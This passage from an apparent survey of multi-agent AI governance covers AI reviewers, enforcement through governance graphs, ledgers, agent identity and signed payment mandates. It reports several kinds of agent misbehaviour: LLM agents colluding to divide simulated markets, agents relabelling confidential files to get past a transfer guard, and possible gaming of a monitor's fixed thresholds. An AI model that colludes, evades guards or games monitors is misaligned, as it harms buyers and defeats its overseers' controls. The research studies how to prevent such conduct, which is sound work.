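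A different method of checking may help more than a different model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a verifier that examines each step of an argument with two judges that assess the whole. When at least one of any two checkers got a problem wrong, both did in only 14% to 36% of cases, though these figures come from only 15 problems. When the step-by-step verifier and one judge had to agree, 95% to 96% of the accepted answers were correct, but more than half of the problems were left undecided. For the laptops, an ordinary program could compare the memory, price and quantity with the specification, and the reviewer agent could concentrate on what the program can't check, such as an ambiguous warranty.

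The firm also has to decide how strict the reviewer should be. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested one open-weight model with 12 different sets of instructions for finding errors. Stricter instructions led it to miss fewer errors but also to reject more sound proofs. Combining instructions reduced its share of missed errors to 14%, while GPT-5.2 missed 5%. Judging a reviewer's competence therefore takes more than one measure, and a firm that reports only how many errors its reviewer catches leaves out how much sound work it rejects.

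### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Scientific conferences have tested AI reviewers on real submissions. Human reviewers disagree a great deal among themselves, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of an AI reviewer's performance. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

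At the Agents4Science conference in October 2025, AI reviewers decided which papers human experts would review. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then used both kinds of review to accept 48 papers (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

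| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average difference from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its positive results had been cherry-picked. Such leniency could change the outcome, because a 6 from Gemini was enough to send a paper forward even if GPT-5 and Claude each gave it a 3.

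No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the comparison can reveal papers the AI reviewers overrated but not good papers they rejected. Some of the problems needed a different kind of check, so a separate system searched the web for every cited work. It flagged at least one reference in more than half of the submissions.

The conference AAAI-26 gave its AI reviewer a much weaker role. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, which was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation. It did not replace any human reviewer. In a voluntary survey, 46.6% of the committee members who responded said the AI had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their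 evaluation of the paper.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged whether 2,960 individual criticisms by human and AI reviewers were correct, significant and supported by evidence. The criticisms covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

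Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned, so an AI reviewer can add something to a human panel, but a second AI reviewer would probably add less. Kim, Yoon and colleagues also found 16 weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the humans didn't share, including losing track of material across long files and exaggerating minor faults.

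### When checking fails

Multi-agent systems often include an agent that checks the others' work, but that agent can itself fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a list of 14 types of failure, and applied it to 1,642 records of systems at work. Three of the types concern verification and account for 23.5% of the failures. The system stopped too early in 6.2% of the failures, made no check or an incomplete one in 8.2%, and checked incorrectly in 9.1%.

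Superficial checks were a common problem. In a system that wrote a chess program, the verifier confirmed that the code compiled but not that the program followed the rules of chess. The equivalent mistake in the laptop purchase would be to check that every field of the order form is filled in but not that the contents match the specification. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved one system's success rate by 15.6%.

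The systems in this study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to classify failures by newer models. The table shows how often incorrect verification occurred.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Newer models still make faulty checks, though the frequency varies widely. The figures don't prove that faulty checks caused the failures, since a difficult task could lead to both. A run can also succeed despite a faulty check, so a good result is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the work properly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* proposes that ordinary software, rather than the model, verify the work and decide when to stop.

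Checking becomes harder when agents work for different principals and hold private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents acting on another agent's confirmation without checking it. For example, the firm's reviewer might treat the broker's statement that the laptops have 16 GB of memory as confirmation of the buyer's report, although both had copied the figure from the same seller. In another failure, "detection without consequence", an agent notices a problem but nothing changes. Chains of agents within one system have similar weaknesses. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had passed on any real evidence.

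### Approval without review

A review can improve the work, approve it, or do both. The AI reviewer at AAAI-26 could improve a paper but not accept it. The laptop reviewer does both if it sends back an order for machines with too little memory and then approves the corrected order. If it approves all orders without reading them, it does not improve them.

Those approvals are still valid under the firm's rules. If the reviewer approves an order at 11:55 without reading it, the buyer can bind the firm, but an approval sent after noon, when the reviewer has lost its authority, has no effect however careful the check was. The state table would contain the same entries for a careful reviewer and a careless one if both approved the same orders.

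A model of expectations may also fail to distinguish a reviewer that reads the orders from one that approves them unread. Suppose the buyer's last 200 orders were all correct, and the reviewer approved them all. The buyer expects the next approval, the supplier expects to ship, and the finance department expects to pay. Each has good reason to continue with either kind of reviewer, because the two differ only in what they would do with a bad order, and none of these orders was bad.

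A defender of the expectations view could include what everyone expects to happen to a bad order, just as game theorists specify what players would do in situations that never arise. But the participants may all wrongly believe that the reviewer would refuse a bad order. This is similar to Stotts's watchdog, except that here the reviewer exists, holds the role and responds to every order. Frequent mistakes would eventually expose a reviewer that never refuses anything. If mistakes are rare, or the reviewer shares the buyer's errors, people could go on trusting it for years.

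The firm can test the reviewer by sending it deliberately flawed orders, as Song did with code and documents. If it approves ten orders that each break the specification in an obvious way, it isn't reviewing them. Catching all ten is less conclusive, because the person who planted the flaws may not have thought of the mistakes that the buyer and reviewer share. Past orders that turned out wrong after delivery are a better test for shared mistakes, provided the reviewer sees only the information available when the order was placed. The firm should run the test through its real purchasing software, with a supplier's consent or a dummy account, to find out whether a refusal stops the order.

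## Changing the rules and changing the agents

Flawed orders can test one reviewer in one firm, while a broader experiment can test whether an institution is more than what its occupants expect of each other. If it is, changing the rules while keeping the agents should change what happens, and some guarantees should hold when different agents take over the roles under the same rules.

### The substitution test

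For the laptop purchase, the firm could raise its review threshold from $5,000 to $25,000 without changing any of the five agents. The $18,000 order would go straight to the supplier. Or the firm could keep its rules and give the buyer a new model that often tries to skip review. Unapproved orders still won't reach a supplier if the purchasing software rejects them. But if the only safeguard is a sentence in the buyer's instructions, the result depends on whether the new model follows it.

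In Gurney and Morstatter's equation, the new threshold changes the institution, L, and the new model changes its occupants' aims and beliefs, Π. In practice these changes are hard to separate because agents read the rules, so a buyer that learns of the new threshold stops expecting the reviewer to look at its order. Someone who thinks institutions consist of expectations would therefore also predict that a new rule changes behaviour. Evidence against that view has to come from cases where the agents' expectations stay the same or turn out to be wrong.

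*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) varied both the rules and the agents in a simple game. Three agents hold different amounts of a resource, and each decides how much to give to a common fund. The agents succeed if the fund reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a rule determines who is eliminated, and any agents left after a failed final round are eliminated too. Chen ran 33,924 games with five rules, seven models and 228 combinations of resources and thresholds. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

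| Model playing all three agents | No one until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

For each of the seven models, the share of agents eliminated was between 22 and 58 percentage points higher under the worst rule than under the best. But the best rule varied by model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A firm that tests a rule with one model would therefore have to test it again before changing models.

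For all seven models, eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 situations. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. The two richer agents could reach it by themselves, but under this rule they can also give nothing and let the poorest be eliminated.

By contrast, GovSim, a 2024 simulation, had no outside enforcement. Its agents shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and could discuss how much each should take, but nothing blocked or penalised those that took too much. Most models used up the resource and only the strongest sometimes preserved it, so the outcome without enforcement depended heavily on the model.

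### Governance graphs

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want to supply such enforcement from outside the agents. They doubt that training alone can guarantee good behaviour. A model may acquire goals that its developers never intended, or treat its instructions as optional when they conflict with a goal. Agents that each behave well alone may also collude. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose to change the agents' surroundings so that following the rules is each agent's best choice.

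Their main tool is the *governance graph*, a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another. A companion paper with the same main title, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), applies it to simulated firms. A firm starts in good standing and can move down through a warning and a fine to suspension, but it can also recover. Warnings expire, and two clean rounds in a row earn a credit that reduces a fine.

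A machine-readable file, the manifest, contains the graph and the size of each penalty. Two programs apply it, and neither uses a language model. The *Oracle* monitors public market data and opens a case when certain figures cross fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change their output in the same direction at once, firms whose output stays unusually similar, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one product. If the manifest allows it, the *Controller* then changes the firm's standing and records the change in a log.

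Like the electronic institutions of the 2000s, this design keeps the rules outside the agents, but it relies mostly on enforcement. A firm that is willing to pay can keep colluding until it is suspended.

### Collusion in a simulated market

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The simulation has two firms and two products. Suppose each product's price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units sold. The first firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the second has the opposite costs. If they compete in both products, each firm sells about 23 units of the one it makes more cheaply and 13 of the other, at about $63 each, and earns about $722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it sells 30 units at $70 and earns $900.

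Each firm gains about $178, and buyers pay more for fewer goods. This can happen without any messages between the firms, because each only has to notice that its profit rises when both keep to one product.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterring this as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is a firm's gain from collusion in each round, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the sanction's expected cost. If p is 50%, a gain of $178 requires an expected cost of at least $356.

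The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs each. All agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The second condition added a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market. The third applied the governance graph, and each firm received a notice every round with its own standing, its rival's standing, any penalties, and advice on how to recover. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more each product's sales were concentrated in one firm, than in the competitive outcome.

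| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Collusion fell under the graph for GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for all three pairings of these models. The ban did not reliably reduce collusion. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average collusion grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The Controller enforced the graph's penalties, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

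The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the grade measures much the same things that the Oracle punishes. Firms could lower their grade by learning to make both products while still holding back total output, and buyers would still pay too much. The drop in profit is some evidence that competition increased, though the fines may explain part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors.

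### Fines and instructions

A sceptic could say that the fines had nothing to do with the result and that the models were perhaps just following instructions. The notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which lowers the collusion grade.

The written ban was also an instruction and had little effect, so an instruction alone is not enough. But the notices were more specific than the ban, and they came every round with news of the firm's progress. Two more conditions would help separate the explanations. In one, firms would receive the same notices but nobody would deduct the fines. In the other, the fines would reduce firms' profits but the firms would receive no notices. If the notices alone worked just as well, the system could still be useful, but it might fail with a model that detected that the fines were never deducted.

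Other experiments show that the wording of a rule can affect agents' behavior even when its consequences stay the same. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, Chen tested two versions of the rule, only one of which named the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated. The same agent lost under both versions, but naming it raised the rate of targeted elimination from 22% to 81%. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, reports a similar effect in a test with a shared resource, where agents changed their requests when they learned the exact value of a limit that applied either way.

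This fits the expectations view well. A published rule affects agents partly by changing what they expect, so the Cournot results can't show that the rule works in some other way. But Chen also found that, over repeated rounds, leaving out the name only delayed the targeting, because the agents worked out the rule from who disappeared. The rule therefore led to the expectations that explain how the agents then acted.

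### Rules that need a careful buyer

Some rules work only if the agents reason in a particular way. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* compares three sets of rules for its market in expert services. A customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A full treatment costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem, while a basic one costs 2 and fixes only the small one. Having the problem fixed is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

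With no institution, the expert can provide either treatment and charge for either. Under *verifiability*, the customer can see which treatment it received, so the expert must charge the price of that treatment. Under *liability*, the expert must solve the problem but can still overcharge. In theory, either rule doubles the total income of four experts and four customers, from 12 to 24 a round.

Verifiability is supposed to work through competition, which should push the price of the basic treatment to 3 and the full one to 7. The expert then earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. But competition has this effect only if customers compare prices with costs. If an expert charges 3 and 9, it earns 1 on the basic treatment and 3 on the full one, so a careful customer would expect it to recommend the full one every time.

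The GPT-5.1 customers didn't make this comparison. In single-round markets, trade largely broke down unless liability applied or the experts had instructions to care about everyone's income. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought most customers into the market, but fraud continued and verifiability did no better than having no rule. In experiments with people, verifiability and reputation have helped more consistently.

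Changing the rule while keeping the same agents therefore made a large difference in one case and almost none in another. Liability worked partly because the simulation forced experts to solve the problem, but this is also its advantage, because it protected customers that didn't understand the experts' incentives. If the laptop buyer understands the supplier's incentives no better than the GPT-5.1 customers understood the experts', a warranty that the supplier has to honour will protect the firm more than an itemised quote.

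### Better rules or better models

A firm that is unhappy with its agents' results can change the rules or pay for a better model. Han (2026) compared the two in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*. In one test, the clues to a puzzle were on 16 cards, and no agent saw enough of them to solve it alone. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, working under rules that sent every clue to a shared table, beat a 70-billion-parameter version without those rules by 58 percentage points. Both made the same number of calls, but some clues never reached the larger model, so it couldn't reason from them.

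Han distinguishes five sources of a rule's success or failure. The examples here use a rule that every laptop offer must go into a common file.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule removes the actual bottleneck | The buyer had been missing offers and now sees them all |
| Information gets lost on the way | The file has no field for the warranty |
| The last agent can't use the result | The reviewer has every offer but misreads the layout |
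| The rule costs too much | Filing takes so long that offers expire |
| A capable model can do without it | A new buyer collects every offer unprompted |

Han's results on sanctions fit the deterrence condition. In a simulation where some agents could gain by filing false reports, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5% in one setting. When audits couldn't establish whether a report was false, p in the formula was zero, so none of the four levels of the sanction S made any difference.

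These agents were simple programs. When Han gave Llama and Mistral models the chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment couldn't show how sanctions affect a dishonest language model.

Better models made some of the rules redundant. In three further tests, Han's rules gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 no advantage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on them in part and DeepSeek V3.2 heavily. In these tests the models already had the raw information, and the rules only organised it.

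Rules that supply missing information, or that determine who has authority, are less likely to become redundant as models improve. No model, however capable, can work out from the sellers' offers that the finance department has just withdrawn the reviewer's authority. A firm should also be careful about dropping a rule that its current model doesn't need, since it may later switch to a cheaper model that might need it.

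### Enforcers that make mistakes

Even a good rule can fail if the enforcer relies on the wrong record. In Abdullah X's main experiment, an agent needs a specialist to work on a confidential file. A specialist in its own organisation can do the job, but one at another organisation usually offers a higher payoff. The rule forbids sending the file outside unless the agent has approval or the sensitive content has been removed with authorisation.

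The agent broke this restriction in 12.0% of 384 runs when nobody had told it about the rule, and in 7.0% when it had a short version. It never broke the restriction when it had a detailed version, which explained that reformatting a file doesn't lift the restriction. A written rule worked here but not in the Cournot market, perhaps because sending a file is a single, clearly defined act, while collusion builds up over many rounds.

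Abdullah X also tested two software guards. The first checked the file's original permissions and any later approval. Agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 runs, and this guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the task properly. The second guard checked only the file's current label, which the agent could sometimes change by converting or relabelling the file, and it let through 22 violations.

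DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four. A firm that had tested this guard with GPT-4.1 Mini would have seen no violations, and might have discovered the flaw only after changing models. The guard that checked the original permissions gave a guarantee that didn't depend on the model. The detailed written rule had an equally good record with the four models in the experiment, but a fifth model might not follow it.

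Enforcers can also blame the wrong party. *Where Reliability Lives* describes a simulated mining settlement where saboteurs weaken the supports of mine faces at night and a tribunal later rules on the collapses. The tribunal treated a sudden alarm as a reason to examine the site closely, but at first its records didn't show whether an alarm was new. It blamed innocent inhabitants in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. When the records also included the reading before each alarm, the number fell to 4 with the same inhabitants.

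The researchers then made the physical evidence unreadable. A tribunal that could still consult the inhabitants' beliefs blamed innocent people in 60 of 102 cases, while a tribunal without access to those beliefs left all 102 unsolved. An enforcer with poor evidence therefore needs to be able to reach no verdict. In a later test, a truthful eyewitness helped the tribunal name 16 saboteurs correctly, so beliefs were useful when they came from someone who had seen the crime.

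Blame is especially hard to assign in cases of collusion, because each firm's choices can look reasonable on their own. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists this attribution problem as an open challenge. It also covers remedies other than sanctions, such as leniency, whistleblowing, audits and changes to market design.

### Replacing the inhabitants

The same settlement provides the most direct test of what survives a change of agents. The researchers kept its ledger, which accepts or refuses every act, and altered the inhabitants' minds in four ways. They disabled parts of the minds, shut them down mid-task and restarted them, replaced all five with the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and gave the inhabitants false information from a source they trusted.

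Five guarantees held in every run:

1. The settlement had a single accepted history.
2. The ledger refused every invalid act and gave a reason.
3. Restarted agents could recover their duties from the ledger.
4. The ledger never accepted the same work twice.
5. It never accepted a false report that a duty was complete.

In a quiet week, the language-model agents performed 321 to 429 accepted acts, compared with 16 to 18 for the original inhabitants. When someone else had reserved a resource, the original inhabitants kept trying to use it, about 41 times per run, while the language-model agents stopped after one to three attempts.

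The evidence for the fifth guarantee is weaker than it looks. The language-model agents reported completing 2,581 duties, and every report was true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one. The false information tested the second guarantee much harder. All five inhabitants came to believe in a batch of material that had never existed, and the ledger refused all 5,455 of their attempts to use it.

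This is close to an experimental version of the noon case. Every occupant had the same false belief and acted on it for days, but the official record did not change. The parallel is imperfect because the belief was about a batch of material, not anyone's authority. The case still shows that a system's institutional facts can be independent of what its occupants believe. Someone who defends the expectations account and includes officials in it could count the ledger as an official, since its response to each act was predictable.

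One objection is that the result is trivial, because the designers built the ledger to refuse invalid acts. *Where Reliability Lives* replies that engineers also design databases to keep their records consistent, and still have to test that they do so under load. This reply is fair for the guarantees that came under pressure. But none of the agents had an incentive to find a way around the ledger, so the experiment doesn't show how well the ledger would resist an agent that did.

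### The case for aligning the models

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution". Agents increasingly share tools, computing power and other limited resources, which they can overuse even when each agent behaves well. The paper concentrates on sanctions but doesn't call for more punishment, which can be costly or set off further rounds of punishment. It argues that agents must be able to understand sanctions, which should also be legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

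The governance graph partly achieves this through gradual penalties and routes back to good standing. Legitimacy is harder to build into software. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that as long as people bear the consequences of agent institutions, they should have a say in those institutions' values. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* likewise calls for legitimate human authority over collective objectives and acceptable risks.

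There is also a good case for working on the models themselves. In the repeated market for expert services, instructions to care about everyone's income curbed fraud, but verifiability did not. Better judgement can prevent waste that rules can't. The ledger kept the false batch out of the settlement's records, but inhabitants who believed the batch still wasted about 900 attempts per run, while those who distrusted its source wasted none.

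The buying firm can't retrain the sellers' agents, however, and "aligned" doesn't specify whose interests an agent serves. The agents in the Cournot market were instructed to maximise profit, and they did so by dividing the market. Making them more faithful to the firms they represent could make collusion worse. A supplier could choose a model that refuses to collude, but it would give up profit if its rivals chose models that do. A rule for the whole market removes much of that disadvantage, provided the enforcer can detect violations.

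Pierucci and colleagues present their approach as a complement to training. It is still unclear how well the two work together, because most of these experiments changed either the rules or the models and kept the other fixed. Chen varied both in a game with only three agents and found that the best rule depended on the model. *Where Reliability Lives* leaves to future work a test that changes both the ledger's rules and the inhabitants' minds.

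## Who answers for what an agent does in a role

A fine deters a firm only if someone can identify it and collect the money. The Controller in the simulated Cournot market had only two firms to choose between, but a purchase through five agents can go wrong in several places at once. Suppose the 20 laptops arrive for $18,000 and lack the encryption chip that the firm's security specification requires. The buyer chose them and the reviewer approved them. An audit finds that the other supplier had offered laptops with the chip for $19,200, within budget, and that the broker never passed the offer on.

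To hold anyone to account, the firm has to find out which agents acted, what authority each had and what each did. It must then connect those acts to people or companies that can answer for them, and finally obtain a remedy. Each step depends on the one before, so even a perfect record of the purchase helps little if nobody knows whose agent the broker was.

### Which agent did it

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of the assistant that authorised the connection.

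Even the number of agents that took part is hard to determine. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. We can count people by their bodies, but agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. *Thin identity* connects an act to the person or company behind it. *Thick identity* divides the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can reach the unit that misbehaved. Thin identity is enough to establish who pays for the laptops, since the firm is responsible for every copy of its buying agent. When a limit applies to each agent, the rules must also specify whether a copy counts as a new participant, as in the simulation of copied planning programs.

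The case for thick identity rests on an example of twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna is blamed whenever either of them misbehaves. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. If both are happy whenever either gets her way, Anna may confess to what Betty did. Penalties therefore have to be tied to goals rather than names. For example, a marketplace achieves little by suspending one copy of a seller agent if the supplier can start another with the same instructions.

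Thin identity can also fail, because a principal may be abroad, insolvent or impossible to find. Anyone who risks liability also has a reason to hide. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting a new agent is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a fake company.

Credentials are the usual answer. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose one with four layers:

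- an identifier based on a cryptographic key, which the agent proves it controls by signing messages;
- a fingerprint of the model and its origin;
- a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour, which others can compare with what that model should produce;
- a delegation that ties the agent to a responsible human for a limited time.

The scheme uses two fingerprints because a signature shows only who controls the key. An operator could earn a good reputation with one model, then swap in another and keep signing with the same key. Ramil and colleagues prove that their scheme detects such swaps, under stated assumptions about the cryptography and the system. A replacement that behaves like the original except in rare cases would presumably be harder to detect.

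Fingerprints also identify the occupant of a role rather than the role. When the firm updates the model its buyer runs on, the fingerprint changes but the buyer should keep its authority, so someone has to record that the new model has taken over. Records also have to outlast short-lived agents. If the brokerage started a new copy of its broker for this one purchase and deleted it that evening, only a stored credential can connect the missing offer to the brokerage.

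Payment companies have begun to vet agents themselves. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a "Know Your Agent" process for approving partners and payment tokens that work only for a particular agent. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets merchants recognise approved agents with a cryptographic check. A supplier can infer from this approval that Visa knows who runs the buyer agent, but not that the firm has authorised the agent to buy these laptops.

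### Chains of authority

A *mandate* is a recorded grant of authority from a principal to an agent, including its limits and expiry. Agents often pass part of a task to other agents. In a sound chain of mandates, no agent receives more authority than an earlier one had. If the firm authorises its buyer to spend $20,000 until Friday, and the buyer authorises a specialist agent to spend $25,000 until Monday, the specialist can spend at most $20,000, and must do so by Friday.

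If the buyer passes its full limit to two specialists, both chains look valid when each link is checked, but the specialists can together exceed that limit. Someone therefore has to keep a running total for the whole mandate, as the meta-agent does in Sterling's design.

Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it, because a signed mandate still carries a genuine signature after the firm withdraws it. A supplier learns of the withdrawal only if it checks a current list or receives a notice. If mandates expire after an hour, the firm is exposed for at most an hour when no supplier learns of the withdrawal, but a legitimate negotiation may also run out of time.

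Withdrawing an agent's authority is also different from stopping the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) gives these two powers to different parties. The principal can revoke the mandate, which ends the agent's authority to act for it, while the *owner* keeps the agent running and can shut it down. For example, a software company may own an agent that acts for a customer. If the firm in the noon case had rented its reviewer, it could have withdrawn the reviewer's authority in its own register, but it would have needed the vendor to shut the reviewer down.

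In Ferreira's account, the principal answers for the agent's behaviour while the mandate is in force. If there is no mandate, the owner does. This is awkward when the principal has revoked the mandate but the agent hasn't yet received the revocation. The former principal no longer wants the agent to act, but it may be the only party that could have told everyone else that the mandate had ended.

### Signed payment mandates

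Google's payment standard, AP2, turns a mandate into a signed file that other companies' software can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A *checkout mandate* shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a *payment mandate* shows the companies that handle the money that it may pay for them. A person can sign the final purchase directly or leave the agent to complete it within limits. If the buying firm used the second method, the purchase would go roughly like this:

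1. The buyer drafts an *open mandate* with constraints, such as 20 laptops for at most $20,000. Someone at the firm reads and signs it on a trusted screen, which must not run on a language model. The mandate includes the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The supplier sends a signed description of the exact order.
3. The buyer creates a *closed mandate* for that order and signs it with its own key. A hash, a short code computed from the text, ties the mandate to the order, so any later change to the order would show.
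4. The supplier and the payment companies check the signatures and constraints with ordinary code.
5. They return signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the firm authorised and what each party saw. But software can check only constraints that someone has written in a defined format with a method of evaluation. If the open mandate specifies the number of laptops and the price but not the encryption chip, the faulty order passes every check, and the records prove that the firm authorised it.

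AP2 also forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. The rule is meant to stop an agent from using one grant for several purchases. A supplier that sees only its own order can't easily tell whether the agent has complied, so the companies that release the money are in a better position to notice a violation.

The specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, the details of how to resolve disputes, or how long to keep the evidence. Its five roles do not include an internal reviewer, so the firm would have to arrange for the review to happen before the buyer can use its key.

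Proof of what happened does not determine who bears the loss. According to AP2's *Core concepts*, the protocol supplies evidence that payment networks can use to set principles of accountability. PayPal says that accountability rests with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, never with the agent.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a second-hand account in the software vendor TinyFish's newsletter, the rules make cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", but also require defined instructions and controls. If an agent ignores a spending limit, the first rule would make the cardholder responsible, but the recorded instructions would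 show that the cardholder never agreed to the purchase. TinyFish adds that Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides have no category for agent purchases and no field for the contents of a mandate. A Visa paper on payment priorities lists liability frameworks for purchases made without a human present among the things the industry still needs.

### Whether a platform must admit the agent

A marketplace may refuse access to a buyer agent even when the firm using it has properly authorized it. The firm has an account there, and its employees may search, compare and order by hand, but whether it may choose software to do the same is disputed. The temporary court order that blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon didn't finally settle that question.

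In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) define a narrow right to delegate. An account holder could authorise an automated proxy to use privileges the holder already has, and could revoke that authority at any time. The proxy would act under the holder's identity and within the account's existing limits. It would gain no right to scrape data, bypass security checks or ignore traffic limits.

One paper compares three arrangements in an economic model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. If the platform may refuse any agent, it can protect its systems and other users, but it can also wait until the others have invested and then demand a share. Suppose a firm could save $500 by using its buying agent on a marketplace, but adapting the agent would cost $300. If the marketplace can then threaten to block the agent unless it gets half the saving, the firm is left with $250, which doesn't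 cover the cost of adapting it. The firm expects this and never adapts the agent, so an overall gain of $200 is lost.

If users have an unconditional right to send agents, this threat disappears. But an agent's provider doesn't bear all the costs when the agent overloads systems or leaks data, so it spends too little on prevention. Zhang and Xu favour *certified delegation*, under which a platform must admit agents that meet standards for authorisation, security, auditing and traffic, and may refuse the rest.

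The simulations illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of any real dispute. Much depends on who certifies agents, since a platform that wrote the standard itself could use it to keep its veto, while a lax certifier would bring back the risks of unconditional access. Requiring an agent to identify itself and its principal to gain access would help accountability, whereas a ban may encourage agents to pose as people.

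### Reconstructing what happened

To find out what went wrong with the laptops, the firm needs the specification as it stood that day, the sellers' original offers, the register of roles, the version of each model and the input each agent received. As in the review, a summary by the buyer is not enough.

The evidence is spread across organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments by how much common governance the agents share:

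| Tier in Reid and colleagues | Who governs | Where the laptop evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | In the firm's own logs, for its buyer and reviewer |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | In records that a marketplace's rules could require the broker and sellers to keep |
| Open | No central authority | Wherever each party chose to keep it, if anywhere |

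Reid and colleagues conclude that controls become harder for a deploying organisation to apply at each tier. A firm that finds its broker on the open internet can't order the brokerage to hand over its logs after a dispute, so it should agree on access before the purchase. Their framework does not cover people who break rules they have agreed to. If a manager at the brokerage told the broker to hide offers, the remedy would have to come through contracts and the courts.

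Good logs are common, but other safeguards are harder to find. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public sources about agents that act in the world, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. It recorded how clearly a reader could see various functions in each source.

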